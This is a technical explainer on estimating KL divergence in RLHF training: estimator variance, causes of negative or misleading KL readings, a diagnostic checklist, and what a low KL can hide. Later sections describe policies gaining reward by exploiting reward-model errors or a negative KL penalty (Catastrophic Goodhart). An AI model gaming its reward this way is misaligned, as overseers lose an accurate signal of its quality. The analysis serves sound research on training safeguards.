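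| Response | Probability under π | Probability under ref | k1 | Full-vocabulary estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.693 | 0.473 |
| B, right | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 2.671 |
| Mean over π | | | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0 | 0.66 |

Every response from the policy is exactly twice as probable as it is under the reference, so k1 gives the true KL for every response. The full-vocabulary estimate is also correct on average, but it varies with the method chosen. For method B, the first log-ratio is −1.61 and the second is 2.30, and k1 adds them to get 0.69. The full-vocabulary estimator replaces the −1.61 with 0.37, the average over both methods, which no longer offsets the 2.30. Giving the policy a tiny chance of a wrong answer would not change the comparison.

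The proof of the theorem uses an independent copy of the response for each position, then replaces all the copies with a single response. That step leaves out the correlations between positions that make k1 exact in this example.

The example resembles an idealized form of reasoning RL. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimal policy of the penalized objective approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers as β approaches zero. All correct answers to a prompt then have the same log-ratio, so k1 has almost no noise for that prompt. Real runs may stay far from this optimum, and the full-vocabulary estimator can still be the better choice there. But the improvement isn't guaranteed, so it has to be measured on the model being trained.

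### The film-review experiment

Amini and colleagues measured the improvement in the same GPT-2 test in which k3 on whole responses did badly. The reference was GPT-2 fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. They trained the policy from it with direct preference optimization, using a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive of two continuations. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of a review. They split the responses to each prompt into groups of 1, 5 or 10 to see how much the estimates varied.

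The table gives the mean and standard deviation in nats. Each estimate is an average over all the prompts.

| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Full vocabulary | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |
| k3 on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |

The full-vocabulary estimator roughly halved the variance, about the same reduction as doubling the number of responses would give for k1. It also consistently had the lowest standard deviation on individual prompts. The remaining ±0.11 comes from differences between the sampled prefixes, and using more of the vocabulary cannot remove it.

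The average of k3 is 0.48 below that of k1, so r must have averaged about 0.52 in the sample instead of 1. A sample that lacks the rare responses with very large ratios would produce this low average even without the numerical instability that Amini and colleagues give as the cause. They did not test k3 computed per token and summed, which is the more relevant comparison for training logs. When the ratios at single tokens are moderate, most of the noise in this summed k3 should also come from the prefixes, so it could come close to the full-vocabulary estimator while using a fraction of the memory.

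A further experiment applied the full-vocabulary idea to the gradient of the KL penalty during RLHF, again with GPT-2 and a sentiment classifier as the reward. Five training runs used this gradient, and five used the ordinary sampled gradient that corresponds to k1. All five full-vocabulary runs reached high reward at a reasonable KL, while the sampled-gradient runs ended with widely varying rewards and KLs.

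Amini and colleagues then trained 18 models with each method, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and compared them on the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on both reward and KL. Models trained with the full-vocabulary gradient made up 76% of the front, and 95% of the part with a KL below 5 nats. Both shares were statistically significant. This is good evidence that noise in the KL gradient mattered in that setting, but it comes from one small model on one simple task, and they did not repeat the comparison on long reasoning responses.

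They also warn against a shortcut in PPO code, where a slightly older copy of the policy generates the responses. The usual code takes the log-ratio between the old copy and the reference and reweights it to represent the current policy. Replacing that log-ratio with a full-vocabulary KL between the old copy and the reference changes the expected value, because the sum over next tokens still uses the old copy's probabilities. The weights correct only for which prefixes appear in the sample.

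### Top-k KL

Zhang and Ba propose a compromise between sampling and summing over the full vocabulary. At most positions, a few tokens have nearly all the probability. Their top-k estimator computes the terms of the token-level KL exactly for the k most probable tokens under the policy. To estimate the remaining terms, it samples one token from outside the top k, in proportion to the policy's probabilities, and multiplies that token's log-ratio by the total probability outside the top k. On average, this correction equals the missing part of the sum, so the estimate is unbiased for every k.

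In the three-token example with k = 1, the exact term for token A is 0.236, and tokens B and C share the remaining probability of 0.3. The extra token is B with probability 2/3, which gives a correction of 0.3 · (−0.405) = −0.122, and C with probability 1/3, which gives 0.3 · (−0.693) = −0.208. The two possible estimates are 0.114 and 0.028. Weighted by their probabilities, they average to the true KL of 0.085. Their standard deviation is 0.04, compared with 0.08 for k3 and 0.39 for k1.

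With k = 0 the estimator is the same as k1, and with k equal to the vocabulary size it is the exact token-level KL. Zhang and Ba prove that its variance at a given prefix is never higher than the sampled version's, and they explicitly limit this result to a single position. They also show that drawing a separate token for the correction gives lower variance than using the token the policy wrote whenever it falls outside the top k, which happens rarely. Unlike the full-vocabulary KL, a single top-k estimate can be negative, because the correction can outweigh the exact terms.

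The experiments used the method as a penalty in GRPO, with k = 32, to train Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine. The model was evaluated on seven question-answering datasets. Most runs also used a moving reference, which slowly follows the policy.

| KL penalty | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled k3 | Fixed | 31.2% |
| Sampled k3 | Moving | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse KL | Moving | 36.4% |
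| Top-k reverse KL with an entropy-raising term | Moving | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward KL | Moving | 42.3% |

Zhang and Ba credit the gain from 34.8% to 42.3% to the denser and less noisy signal from the top-k terms. The comparison is partly fair because the gradient of k3 as a loss also points along the forward KL. But they used half the learning rate for the top-k forward runs, so the estimator was not the only difference. The top-k reverse KL also removes noise, but alone it gained only 1.6 points over k3. It caught up with the forward version when they added a term that moves probability away from the top k tokens, so much of the benefit may come from keeping the policy's output varied. On math problems they report a smaller gain, from 50.3% to 52.8% on average over six datasets, and attribute it to the moving reference.

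Dropping the correction for the remaining tokens barely affected the search results, with 42.2% for the forward KL instead of 42.3%. In a simulation with random distributions over 32,000 tokens, the truncated version gave more accurate gradients when the sample was small, because its bias caused less error than the noise of the correction. The omission can distort a logged KL value much more. In the three-token example with k = 1, the exact term alone is 0.236 nats, almost three times the true KL.

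## Why a KL reading can be negative or wrong

The KL estimate in a training log can be negative by chance if the batch is too small to average out the noise in k1. It can also be negative because of an error, when the responses were not sampled from the policy whose log-probabilities enter the formula. A larger batch reduces the noise but does not correct the error.

### Readings that are negative by chance

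Near the reference, k1 has a standard deviation of about √(2 · KL), so the mean over n independent samples has a relative error of about √(2/(n · KL)). In Schulman's Gaussian test with a KL of 0.005 nats, the mean of 100 samples has a standard deviation of 0.01, twice the true KL, so the mean is negative about 31% of the time. With 400 samples, it is negative about 16% of the time.

The formula depends only on n · KL, the total KL in the batch. It also works for whole responses if the divergence at each token is small, because the KL and the variance then both grow roughly in proportion to length. In the film-review test, Amini and colleagues averaged one response for each of 512 prompts at a KL of 6.76 nats. The formula predicts a standard deviation of √(2 · 6.76/512) = 0.16, which is what they measured. At KLs this large, chance hardly ever makes a reading negative. For 64 responses at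 5 nats each, a negative mean would be more than 12 standard errors below the true KL. Chance negatives occur mainly at the start of training, when the policy has barely moved.

The tokens of one response are not independent samples. An unusual opening can raise the log-ratio of every token after it, or later tokens can offset earlier ones, so a standard error that treats tokens as independent may be too small or too large. A safer method adds up the log-ratios within each response and computes the standard error from those totals. If the batch has several responses per prompt, the method should first average the totals for each prompt, because KL also varies between prompts.

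Another test doesn't assume a normal distribution or a small divergence. For responses sampled from the policy, r averages at most 1, and so does the product of r over a batch of independent responses. Since this product is non-negative, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds eᵃ with probability at most e⁻ᵃ. The product exceeds eᵃ exactly when the batch's k1 values sum to less than −a, so the probability of a sum below −7 nats is less than one in a thousand.

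This makes some tiny negative readings very suspicious. A mean of −0.001 nats per token over 100,000 tokens adds up to −100 nats, which chance cannot explain. Chance also cannot explain the logged KL of −5,529.82 that a user quoted in the Hugging Face forum post *Unstable PPO training*. The training library, TRL, had displayed a warning that the generation settings might be wrong. The user tried another data type, a minimum length and an explicit end-of-text token, but none helped.

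### Samples from another distribution

Write μ for the distribution that the responses really come from. Adding and subtracting log μ splits the log-ratio into two parts:

log π − log ref = (log μ − log ref) − (log μ − log π).

Averaging over μ then gives

average of k1 under μ = KL(μ‖ref) − KL(μ‖π).

If μ is the policy π, then KL(μ‖π) is zero and the remaining term is the KL we want. Otherwise the reading is a difference between two divergences, and it is negative whenever KL(μ‖π) is the larger of the two. Taking more samples doesn't correct this, because the average converges to that difference instead of the KL we want.

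In the earlier three-token example, π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the true KL is 0.085 nats. If a program samples from the reference by mistake, k1 averages −0.092, which is minus the forward KL. k3 averages +0.115, because r averages 1.207 under the reference instead of 1. The negative k1 average is a sign of the mistake, but the k3 average looks normal because it is positive, even though it is 35% too high.

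### Correcting the value with importance weights

The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each sample's value by π/μ. The μ in the denominator cancels the probability of drawing the sample, which leaves an average over the policy. In the example, the weights for tokens A, B and C are 1.4, 0.667 and 0.5. The weighted k1 values are 0.471, −0.270 and −0.347, and their average over the reference's samples is 0.085, the true KL. Amini and colleagues give the same formula for responses from an older copy of the policy. Importance weighting requires the true probability of each sample under μ, and μ must be positive wherever the policy is.

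For a whole response, the weight is a product of token ratios, which makes it very noisy. The usual measure of this noise is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. If the log-ratios are Gaussian, the effective sample size is a fraction exp(−2 · KL(π‖μ)) of the batch size. At a divergence of 0.001 nats per token, that fraction is 37% for 500-token responses and about one in nine million for 8,000-token responses.

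With real ratios, the effective sample size can fall sooner than the Gaussian formula predicts. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on responses from a copy that kept its initial weights. The effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, three steps earlier than predicted. At that step, importance weighting stopped keeping the run close to on-policy training. They used importance weights to correct the policy gradient, but a weighted KL estimate depends on the same kind of ratios.

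Programs can limit the noise by capping extreme weights or discarding the samples that have them, but either choice brings back some bias. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes this as common practice. Another option is to weight each token only by its own ratio. This corrects the next-token distribution but, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, not the distribution of prefixes.

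A full-vocabulary KL computed on the wrong prefixes has the same fault. Li and colleagues found that in training with a stale sampler, a KL measured on the sampler's prefixes failed to detect some collapses.

### Stale batches

PPO-style training often takes several optimizer steps on one batch, and asynchronous systems generate responses with old weights while the trainer moves on. If a program computes k1 with the current policy on those responses, the average is

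KL(old‖ref) − KL(old‖π).

The subtracted term is never negative, so the average cannot rise above the old copy's KL, however far the policy moves. Suppose the three distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for the reference, 1 for the old copy and 1.2 for the current policy. The true KL has risen from 0.5 to 0.72 nats, but k1 on the old samples averages 0.48. If the policy moves to 2.2, the true KL is 2.42 and k1 averages −0.22. On the first batch of a run, when the old copy is the reference, the average turns negative as soon as the policy changes.

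This calculation treats the current policy as independent of the batch. In practice, the optimizer has already trained the policy on the same responses, which adds a bias that depends on the rewards. A simple fix is to log the KL of the policy that sampled the batch, using log-probabilities from before the first update on it. This estimate is slightly out of date, but it is valid for the time of sampling.

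Larger updates widen the gap between the old copy and the current policy. In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Huang, Liu and von Werra describe an effect of this kind in their reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code. PyTorch's Adam optimizer took more aggressive early steps than TensorFlow's, and the approximate KL after two epochs was 0.0024 with PyTorch and 0.0004 with TensorFlow. They guessed that the larger updates inflate the KL penalty, so the model optimizes the penalty instead of the reward and the KL turns negative. But minimizing a correctly sampled KL can only bring it down to zero, so their explanation also requires a sampling error.

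### Temperature, truncation and minimum length

Generation programs often change the policy's distribution before drawing a token. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability is at least p. If the trainer computes log-probabilities from the unmodified distribution, μ and π differ even though the weights are identical.

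The table shows the resulting averages in two cases. In the first, the policy is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the reference is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the policy is more concentrated. The second case swaps the two distributions.

| Policy | Sampling | True KL | Average k1 | Average k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concentrated than ref | Temperature 0.7 | 0.085 | 0.184 | 0.070 |
| More concentrated than ref | Top-k, k = 2 | 0.085 | 0.172 | 0.060 |
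| Flatter than ref | Temperature 0.7 | 0.092 | 0.026 | 0.086 |
| Flatter than ref | Top-k, k = 2 | 0.092 | −0.058 | 0.067 |

k1 can therefore be too high or too low. RL often makes a policy more concentrated, and these settings then inflate k1. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL warns about the negative reading that a flatter policy can produce. With top-k sampling, the model can spread out its probability so that the top tokens become less probable than under the reference, but the program still selects them.

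A negative reading matters most when it also serves as a penalty, because subtracting β times a negative number adds to the reward. Hugging Face notes that this may be easier for the model to exploit than the task itself. Suppose generation always takes the most probable token, and a policy is almost uniform over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, with a slight preference for the reference's most probable token at each position. The policy would write exactly the same text as the reference. Where the reference gives its top token a probability close to 1, the log-ratio is about −10.8 nats, so the model would gain a bonus of about 10.8β per token for becoming nearly random.

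A forced minimum length has a similar effect because it bans the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. The reading goes negative when the policy gives the banned token a much higher probability than the reference does. If the policy gives it 0.9, the reference gives it 0.02, and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, each of those tokens is about ten times less probable under the policy. k1 is then −2.28 at each such position, while the true token-level KL is 3.20. Other rules that ban tokens, such as constraints that force valid JSON, create the same kind of gap between k1 and the true KL. Hugging Face describes the opposite case, in which a model makes the end-of-text token very improbable and the others very probable, but that would push the reading slightly up.

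For PPO, Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution, with top-k and top-p off and no minimum length. To sample at a temperature other than 1, one can divide the logits, the model's raw scores, by that temperature before computing log-probabilities. Huang and colleagues found this step in OpenAI's code. In an informal test without it, the KL rose faster than expected and performance suffered.

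Rescaling both models gives a valid KL, but it is the KL between the rescaled distributions. In the concentrated case above, it is 0.136 nats at temperature 0.7, compared with 0.085 at temperature 1. KL curves from runs at different temperatures are therefore not directly comparable.

### Masks, token sequences and dropout

Responses in a batch have different lengths, so programs fill the shorter ones with padding tokens and use a mask to exclude the padding from the KL. If the mask misses some padding, the KL includes tokens that the policy never chose. It is also easy to mask too much, because many language models have no padding token of their own and programs often reuse the end-of-text token. A program that then masks every token with that ID also excludes the real end-of-text token, so the KL leaves out any change in how readily the model stops. OpenAI's 2019 code was unusual because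 it kept sampling past the end-of-text token until it reached a fixed length, so the tokens after that point were real samples.

Padding can also shift the position numbers that a model receives, which changes its log-probabilities for the real tokens. If the policy and the reference receive the same wrong positions, both sets of log-probabilities are wrong but still look consistent with each other.

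Li and colleagues list two further sources of error. Converting a response to text and back can produce different tokens from the ones the policy sampled, so the generation program should pass token IDs to the trainer. Selecting responses by their reward, or postponing long ones to a later batch, changes the sample. An average over only the finished responses will be too low if the unfinished ones tend to have a larger total KL.

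Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the policy's log-probabilities differ from one calculation to the next. If the trainer uses dropout but the generation program and the reference do not, then before the first update the responses are sampled from the reference distribution but scored by a perturbed policy. The average of k1 is then the negative of the forward KL, KL(reference ‖ perturbed policy), so the logged KL starts below zero. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies without dropout, and Huang and colleagues list this among the details to copy.

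### Different numerics in generation and training

Large training systems usually generate text with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with separate software, such as PyTorch's FSDP. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) notes that both define the same policy in principle. In practice, numerical differences give the same token different probabilities. The two programs use different code for the same operations and may add numbers in a different order, which affects the result because computers round after each addition. Lower-precision number formats widen the gap.

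*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) measured the KL between vLLM and FSDP during reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems. Although the two engines had the same weights, the KL stayed above zero throughout training in BF16, the standard 16-bit format. It was exactly zero when both engines used matching low-level code.

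*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows how such differences can distort a logged KL. The paper compares two runs training Qwen3-1.7B on math problems, one using vLLM for generation and the other using VeXact, an engine built to match the trainer bit for bit. With vLLM, the average per-token difference in log-probability was small, but the largest in a batch could be close to 1 nat.

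In one vLLM setup where the trainer recomputed the old policy's log-probabilities, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the VeXact run stayed around 0.93. During those steps, k1 and k3 stayed nearly flat and close to their values in the VeXact run. These estimators compared the current policy with the copy that generated the batch, not with the fixed reference, but the same sampling identity applies.

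The paper attributes the low k1 to cancellation between positive and negative tokens, but cancellation also happens in the VeXact run, and the identity gives a more specific reason. The recomputed k1 averages KL(μ‖π) − KL(μ‖old), where μ is the vLLM sampler and "old" is the trainer's version of the same weights. The second term is the mismatch between the engines, which was the problem in this run, and subtracting it lowers k1. In another setup, the trainer used vLLM's own log-probabilities for the old policy, which removes the subtracted term, and both k1 and k3 rose noticeably.

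For KL to the reference, the source of log π matters in the same way. If the trainer computes it, k1 averages to KL(μ‖ref) − KL(μ‖π), which can be too low. If the inference engine supplies it, k1 averages to KL(μ‖ref), which is a real divergence, but for the sampler μ rather than the trainer's policy π. This second reading does not start at zero because it includes the numerical mismatch between the two engines from the first step. The gap between the two readings can also grow later in training, and some practitioners monitor it as a warning sign.

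### An ordered check

A reading that looks wrong may be correct. For example, a k1 penalty in the loss does not keep the policy close to the reference, so a high KL can reflect real drift. The following checks start with the easiest, and each covers something the earlier ones can miss.

1. Compute the KL at step 0, when the policy and the reference have identical weights. k1 should be zero at every token, apart from rounding. If it isn't, likely causes are dropout, different number formats, different inputs to the two models, or log-probabilities from two different engines. A zero does not clear the sampler, because two identical models give a log-ratio of zero on any token, wherever it came from. It also doesn't clear padding or position errors that affect both models equally.

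2. Compute the standard error from response totals, and add up k1 over the whole batch. A mean within two standard errors of zero is compatible with a very small KL. A total far below −7 nats points to an error, although a run of several thousand steps may cross that line a few times by chance.

3. Plot k1 beside k3 on the same tokens. Their difference is the average of r − 1, which should be zero within its standard error. In the three-token example, sampling from the reference raises the average of r to 1.21, and sampling the concentrated policy at temperature 0.7 lowers it to 0.89. An average well above 1 is the clearer sign. One below 1 may only mean that the batch lacks the rare tokens with very large ratios.

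4. Recompute the log-probabilities of the same token IDs in the trainer and compare them with those the sampler reported. Li and colleagues do this with the weights that generated the responses and again with the current weights. The first comparison isolates numerical differences, and the change between the two is due to stale weights. The largest differences need a look as well as the average, since VeXact's developers found large gaps behind a small mean. This check also exposes wrong positions, misaligned tokens and unrecorded temperatures, provided that the sampler reports the probabilities it actually drew from.

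5. Generate a small batch with the current weights, at temperature 1 and without truncation, and compute the full-vocabulary KL at each position. The responses must be new, because exact arithmetic on old prefixes still averages over the wrong prefixes. If the result agrees with k1 on the same responses but not with the training log, the fault lies in how the run samples or selects its responses, or in how the logging code masks and averages them. If the two disagree on the new responses by much more than their standard errors, the code that computes the log-probabilities is the place to look.

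## Differences in rare outputs that a low KL reading can hide

A low KL reading can hide an important change even when the responses come from the right policy. Sometimes the estimate is too low because the batch lacks the rare responses that account for most of the KL. In other cases the estimate is accurate and the true KL is small, because KL is an average in which rare outputs have little weight.

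### An answer that almost disappears

Suppose the reference policy answers "I don't know" 10% of the time, and training reduces this to one in a million. All other answers keep their relative probabilities. The true KL is 0.105 nats, and a batch of 1,000 responses from the trained policy has only a 0.1% chance of containing an "I don't know".

In a batch with none of the rare responses, every response has r = 0.9, because the policy has spread the freed probability over the other answers. k1 is −log 0.9 = 0.105 for each response, so its average matches the true KL. k3 is 0.9 − 1 + 0.105 = 0.005 for each response, about a twentieth of the true KL.

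The missing 0.1 nats comes from the rare response "I don't know". It has r = 0.1/0.000001 = 100,000, so its k3 is about 99,987. Its probability is one in a million, so it contributes about 0.1 nats to the expected k3. When one such response appears in a batch of 1,000, the k3 reading jumps to about 100 nats, some 950 times the true KL, while the k1 reading falls only from 0.105 to 0.094.

k3 is still unbiased here, but its tail is so long that a typical reading is far from the mean. Its standard deviation for one sample is 100 nats, compared with 0.012 for k1. Bringing the standard error of k3 down to 10% of the KL would take about 90 million responses.

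The same problem can arise at a single token or over whole responses. For any positive number a, the policy generates responses with r ≥ a at most 1/a times as often as the reference does. If a is ten times the batch size, at least 90% of batches sampled from the policy contain no such response, no matter how often the reference generates them.

The film-review model whose k3 estimates varied so widely is a real example of this. Training had made negative reviews rare, and Amini and colleagues found that the extreme ratios often came from negative reviews to which the reference assigned high probability. The effect was worst for neutral and negative prompts, where a negative review had been a natural continuation before training.

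In a training log, k3 would stay near 0.005 for hundreds of steps and then might jump to 100 for one step. Smoothing the curve or deleting the jump as an outlier removes the samples that make k3 unbiased. The gap between k1 and k3 is more useful. In a batch without the rare answer, the gap is 0.1, which is the share of the reference's output missing from the batch. However, truncated sampling can produce a similar gap.

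### An answer that appears from nowhere

Now suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.001 to an answer that has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under the reference. Probabilities as small as 10⁻³⁰ are ordinary for whole responses. For example, a particular string of 50 tokens has about this probability if the reference gives each token a probability of one quarter. The new answer could therefore be a stock paragraph that the policy has learned to insert.

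The policy gives the new answer with probability 0.001, and the answer's log-ratio is 62, so it adds 0.001 · 62 ≈ 0.06 nats to the KL. About 90% of batches of 100 responses don't contain it, and in those batches k1 averages −0.001 and k3 is almost exactly zero. If one of the 100 responses is the new answer, both estimators give about 0.6, which is ten times too high. k3 has no advantage over k1 here because r is nearly zero for this answer, so the control variate r − 1 changes a value of 62 by only 1.

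Larger samples help more in this case than with the vanished answer. About 3,000 responses give a 95% chance of including the new answer at least once. As a rule of thumb, if an output doesn't appear in n independent responses, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n. If it doesn't appear in 100 responses, for example, the policy could still produce it up to about 3% of the time.

Computing the KL over the full vocabulary at each position can reduce the problem. If the new answer departs from the usual ones at a single token, the exact sum at that position includes the 0.06 nats even when the sampled token is an ordinary one. The sum also gives the correct 0.105 nats for the vanished answer if that choice falls at one token. But if the new answer diverges gradually over many tokens, most of its KL lies at prefixes that aren't in the batch, and exact sums at the sampled prefixes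 miss it.

### Clipping the log-ratio

Values like 62 can destabilize training, so some programs clip the log-ratio. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse a version that limits the log-ratio of a whole response to between −τ and τ. This limit lets them bound the sampling error of the average, and the bound grows in proportion to τ.

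Clipping biases the KL estimate by at most the average amount by which log-ratios exceed τ in absolute value, and more data does not reduce this bias. With τ = 10, the stock paragraph contributes 0.010 nats instead of 0.062, so the reading settles near 0.009 while the true KL is 0.061. The clipped average also cannot exceed τ, so if a run reaches 80 nats per response and τ is 20, the chart will level off at or below 20.

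Clipping also limits the penalty on each response: once the response's log-ratio exceeds τ, the penalty does not increase if the response becomes even less typical of the reference.

For the vanished answer, the same clip barely affects k1, because it changes a value of −11.5 to −10 once in a million samples. But capping r at 10 inside k3 prevents the rare sample from contributing the missing 0.1 nats, so k3 stays near 0.005 for any sample size.

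Tang and colleagues propose setting τ from a quantile of the log-ratio's size. For n prompts with K responses each and an allowed failure probability δ, they define

α = √(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nK),

and choose τ so that a fraction 2α of the responses exceeds it. With 1,000 prompts, one response each and δ = 0.05, α is 0.094 and the rule clips about 19% of the responses. That is far too many for a diagnostic, since an answer that appears once in a thousand responses would be among those clipped. The rule has a different purpose, which is to minimize a worst-case bound on the error in the training objective. They also describe it as a heuristic when τ comes from the same batch that it clips.

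A program that clips its penalty can still log the unclipped average. It can also log the fraction of responses it clipped, which shows how much the clipped and unclipped averages might differ.

### Large changes at a small true KL

More data cannot help if the KL itself is small. Suppose the reference produces some harmful output once in a million responses, and training raises this to one in a hundred. If all other responses keep their relative probabilities, the KL is

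0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

No policy can produce that much harmful output at a lower KL. The table gives the smallest KL for other rates of harmful output, each starting from one in a million.

| Rate under the policy | Times the reference rate | KL | Pinsker's limit on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.0004 | 1.3 points |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.006 | 5.4 points |
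| 1% | 10,000 | 0.082 | 20 points |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1.06 | 73 points |
| 50% | 500,000 | 6.2 | None |

The last column uses Pinsker's inequality, the standard way to turn a KL into a limit on behaviour. Let TV, the total variation distance, be the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. Then

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

At a KL of 0.082 nats, no kind of output can have become more than about 20 percentage points more likely. That bound is too loose when a rise of one point matters. To guarantee that no kind of output rises by more than one point, the KL for the whole response would have to be below 0.0002 nats.

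Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the inequality gives no information once the KL reaches 2 nats. A policy that drifts by 0.01 nats per token reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound replaces the right side with √(1 − e^(−KL)), which always stays below 1 but is already 0.93 at 2 nats and 0.997 at 5.

A more informative bound takes the rarity of the output into account. If an output has probability q under the reference, its probability under the policy is at most

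(KL + 0.69) / log(1/q).

If an output has a probability q of one in a million under the reference policy, log(1/q) is 13.8. A policy with a KL of 5 nats could produce this output 41% of the time. Rarity under the reference gives only weak protection, because the KL needed to make an output common grows with the logarithm of its rarity. Making the output a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 to log(1/q).

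A small KL also doesn't ensure that a reward model stays accurate. In the analysis by Tang and colleagues, when the policy changes, the reward model's typical error can grow to as much as √(1 + χ²) times its error on the training data. The χ² divergence depends on the square of π/ref, so rare outputs affect it much more than they affect KL. In the harmful-output example, the maximum factor is about 10 if the training data came from the reference, even though the KL is 0.082.

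Suppose the reward model's only mistake is to overrate the harmful output by 1 point. Its root-mean-square error on the reference's text is then 0.001, but the mistake adds 0.01 to the policy's average reward. This gain is small because the error is only 1 point, but an error of thousands of points would make training strongly favor the same rare output.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when reward errors can be that large. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They model the proxy reward, which training maximizes, as the true utility plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty can keep the error from dominating.

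What a low KL reading can hide depends on the tail of the reward distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0, as it does in a power law. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

If the rewards of the reference's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any reward level and any positive KL bound, some policy has an average reward above that level and a KL below that bound. The proof constructs such a policy from a constant c and a high reward threshold t. The policy raises the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, multiplying the probability of each by the same factor, and scales down the probabilities of the rest.

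Responses above the threshold are worth at least t each, so they add roughly c or more to the average reward. If F(t) is the reference's probability of a reward above t, the KL is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/F(t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t. The KL therefore shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, while the gain in reward stays at c or above. With c = 10, a power law F(t) = t⁻³ and an exponential tail F(t) = e⁻ᵗ give very different costs for that gain:

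| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t under the policy | KL with the power law | KL with the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The result also holds for language models because the reward depends only on the finished text and adding a token changes the text deterministically. A policy can therefore reweight whole responses in any way by adjusting its token probabilities. The construction multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the KL between the response distributions equals the KL between the reward distributions.

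If true utility has a light tail, however, a KL near zero keeps its average close to the reference's. For a normally distributed utility, a KL of d nats can raise the average by at most √(2d) standard deviations, or 0.4 standard deviations at 0.08 nats. A policy can therefore have an enormous proxy reward and a negligible KL, yet be no more useful than the reference.

By contrast, if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, then average utility under the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. This follows mainly from independence. The factor exp(reward/β) in the optimal policy is the product of one factor for utility and one for error. When utility and error are independent, the error factor does not change the distribution of utility, which is therefore the same as if training had used the true utility. The limit also requires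 tails thinner than every exponential, because otherwise the objective has no maximum at small β.

Kwa and colleagues also show that light tails do not guarantee unlimited utility when error and utility are not independent. In their example, utility is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from responses with utility in that range. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average utility of such responses as 0. It should be 1, because utility near the top of the range still makes a very high score more likely, but average utility stays bounded either way.

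A similar division between heavy and light tails appears when the KL penalty is replaced with a rule that keeps only responses above a reward threshold. Switching to another constraint therefore may not remove the problem.

### What real reward models look like

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random-token sequences with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts they generated with Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia rewards on random tokens and the Starling rewards on Llama's text were both roughly normal. Starling's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

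Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences with high Starling rewards, using a method designed to find adversarial prompts. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence but raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

This is decent evidence that these two models did not have the kind of tail the theorem requires, but weaker evidence about reward models in general. A sample of 16,000 is too small to learn much about events rarer than one in 10,000, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The tests also measured the whole reward, not the error in it. Both models are small by current standards.

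Even when the reward error is light-tailed, true quality can fall in RLHF as the proxy reward keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues explain this by a dependence between error and utility, but their favourable theorem assumes the two are independent.

### How far the heavy-tail theorem applies

The theorem establishes that certain policies exist, but training might not find them. In the last row of the table, the high-reward responses have probability 10⁻¹⁸ under the reference. An optimizer that learns from its own samples would never see one at the start of training, so it would need a path of intermediate responses that also score well. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and they consider it more likely that reward and KL both grow than that the KL vanishes.

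They are more worried about runs that adjust β to hold the KL near a fixed target. A finite KL limits how large a light-tailed utility can get, but a heavy-tailed error can keep growing. They argue informally that once the reward is large, the policy can gain more by giving up quality than by exploiting the reward less often.

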